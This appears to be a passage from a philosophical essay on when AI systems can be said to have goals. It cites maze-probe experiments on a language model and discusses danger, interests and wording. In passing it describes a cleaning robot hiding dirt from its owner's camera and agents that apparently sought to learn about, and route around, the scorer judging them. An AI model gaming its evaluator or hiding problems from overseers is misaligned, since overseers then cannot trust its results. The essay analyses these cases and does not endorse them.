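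Failure at a task is also poor evidence that a system lacks the goal, since it may lack the ability instead. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore estimates a model's abilities from its performance on subtasks and measures how far the model uses them on the whole task. Similarly, a student who can do every step of an exam question but hands in a blank page probably doesn't lack the ability.

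### Tests that intervene

A tram and a driverless taxi may both reach the station every morning, but the tram only appears to have the goal of getting there. If a tree falls across the road, the taxi finds another route, while the tram stops. The taxi also stores the station's address and will go elsewhere if someone changes it, whereas nothing in the tram represents the station.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (ICLR 2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a related definition of agency from Kenton and colleagues, under which an agent would adapt its policy if it were aware that its decisions influenced the world differently. For example, a taxi heading to the station would stop using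 a bridge if it learned that the bridge now led away from the station.

Putting a tree in the road tests the prediction claim in new conditions. Changing the stored address tests the representation claim more directly, because it shows whether the stored state guides what the taxi does.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through small mazes, one step at a time, to a goal square. Its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or mirrored a maze or swapped the start with the goal, so the model wasn't simply following a habit such as moving right.

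The researchers also added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves it made off a shortest path were towards the key. Supposing that the model was trying to reach the goal square still predicted most of its behaviour, since it got there in 98.9% of these runs, but did not predict its tendency to move towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues then trained *probes*, small programs for reading information from a model's internal activity. The researchers used them to recover a rough map of the maze, including the model's own position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. The map helps us interpret mistakes. A step away from the real goal may be a step towards where the model represents the goal as being. In that case, the model is mistaken about the maze and may not have a different goal.

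But a probe alone can't establish the representation claim, because the information it finds might not guide the model's moves, just as the critic's estimates didn't guide the CoinRun agent's moves. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also points out that such methods assume we can list the possible goals beforehand. A researcher who only looks for a representation of the goal square won't discover that the model's goal involves keys.

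### Whether derived goals are harmless

Knowing that an agent's goals are only derived may reassure some people more than it should, because the agent could keep pursuing those goals after the people whose intentions they came from have changed their minds. A book used as a doorstop stops being one as soon as its user decides to read it, but a landmine, whose purpose is also derived, will still explode after the army that laid it has signed a peace treaty.

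How dangerous an agent is depends on what it will do and what it can do. A derived goal is therefore just as dangerous as an intrinsic one if it guides the agent's actions in the same way. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* says that systems can become difficult to predict, intervene on and govern when they "robustly encode preferred states and pursue them across contexts". That difficulty doesn't depend on where the preferred states came from. Even Fourie, who thinks people impose all of an AI system's ends, says developers have to manage the instrumental goals that follow from those ends.

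There is a better reason to be reassured by some agents that get their goals from people. An agent that always pursues what its user *currently* wants will stop when she wants it to stop. But it is safer because of what its goal is, and would be just as safe if that goal were intrinsic. It would still be dangerous if its user wanted to hurt someone.

It is equally wrong to infer from an agent's intrinsic goals that it is dangerous. On Millikan's theory, a ladybird's organs and instincts have intrinsic purposes, yet ladybirds pose little danger to people. To judge the danger, we should ask whether the representation and prediction claims are true of some harmful outcome, and how capable the agent is of bringing it about. The design claim matters more for deciding whom to blame, since people who lay a landmine, for example, are responsible for the harm it does.

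### From goals to interests

To infer that an agent has interests because it has a goal, we must also assume that reaching the goal is good for the agent. This assumption isn't obvious even for people, who often want things that are bad for them. Calling the goal the agent's own doesn't support it unless "own" already means that the agent benefits, as in Petersen's idea of a function "for itself".

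Some philosophers hold that getting what you want is good for you, whatever it is. On their view, an agent might have interests if its goals are desires and desires don't require feelings. But then booking Ana's train ticket would be good for her AI assistant as well as for her, and a company could improve the lives of a million assistants by giving them easier requests. These conclusions aren't contradictory, but many people would take them as a reason to think that having a goal isn't enough to have interests.

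Freire and colleagues describe two dimensions along which people attribute minds: agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. They say that attributing agency to a system doesn't imply that it has experiences, that things can go well or badly for it, or that it matters morally for its own sake.

A system without goals may still have interests. Strawson's Weather Watchers can't pursue sunshine, but they feel despair without it, so sunshine would presumably be good for them. We might therefore be able to harm a system even if a test shows that it isn't pursuing anything.

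### Plain words and goal talk

We could avoid many of these mistakes by not using the language of goals. For example, we could say that training strengthened the cleaning robot's habit of sweeping dirt under the rug because this kept dirt out of the camera's view. Saying instead that the robot "wants to hide" the dirt would suggest that it has some idea of what its owner would think if she saw the dirt.

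Freire and colleagues argue that descriptions of a system should attribute only the particular capacities it has demonstrated. They point out that even an ordinary verb can suggest more. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", "says" may encourage readers to imagine a speaker with intentions. Once people think of a system as a speaker or a companion, they easily assume it has everything else they expect of people. Fluent text can give the impression of a mind without enough evidence for one. This is a particular danger with chains of thought, which often read like someone thinking aloud.

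Dennett would defend describing a system as having goals wherever this predicts its behaviour well. To take his *intentional stance* towards something, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants. Orseau and colleagues discuss examples that show when this is worth doing. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict the shape of its path, which we can calculate from Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case because "it turns on the heating when the room is cold" is about as simple as "it tries to keep the room warm".

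Their third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level just by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. Describing only the weights would be accurate, but it wouldn't help someone about to play against the program.

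The same is true of agents that might cause harm. A security team that supposes an agent is trying to find out about the scorer will expect it to look for another route when one is closed. If the team thinks of the agent only as a program that produces text and commands, it may close one route and assume that the problem is over. The plainer description could therefore mislead the team more.

But Dennett's policy supports only the prediction claim. Dennett doubts that there is any deeper fact about what a system wants, while Millikan would look for one in its history and inner states. Both can use goal talk for prediction, as long as nobody treats a successful prediction as evidence that the goal is good for the agent or that its designers intended it. They should also say in which conditions the prediction has succeeded, because a goal that fits an agent's behaviour in one building may not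 fit it in another.

The right wording depends on what a listener is likely to infer. "The robot is trying to find your desk" is fine in an office, where people who hear it will know to wave. In an account of the Hugging Face attack, it would be safer to write that most of the agents sampled said one reason they joined was to find out about the scorer, and that they acted as we would expect if they wanted that. This is longer than "the agents wanted to understand the scorer", but it doesn't suggest that anyone knows how training produced the motive, or that the agents had anything to gain.
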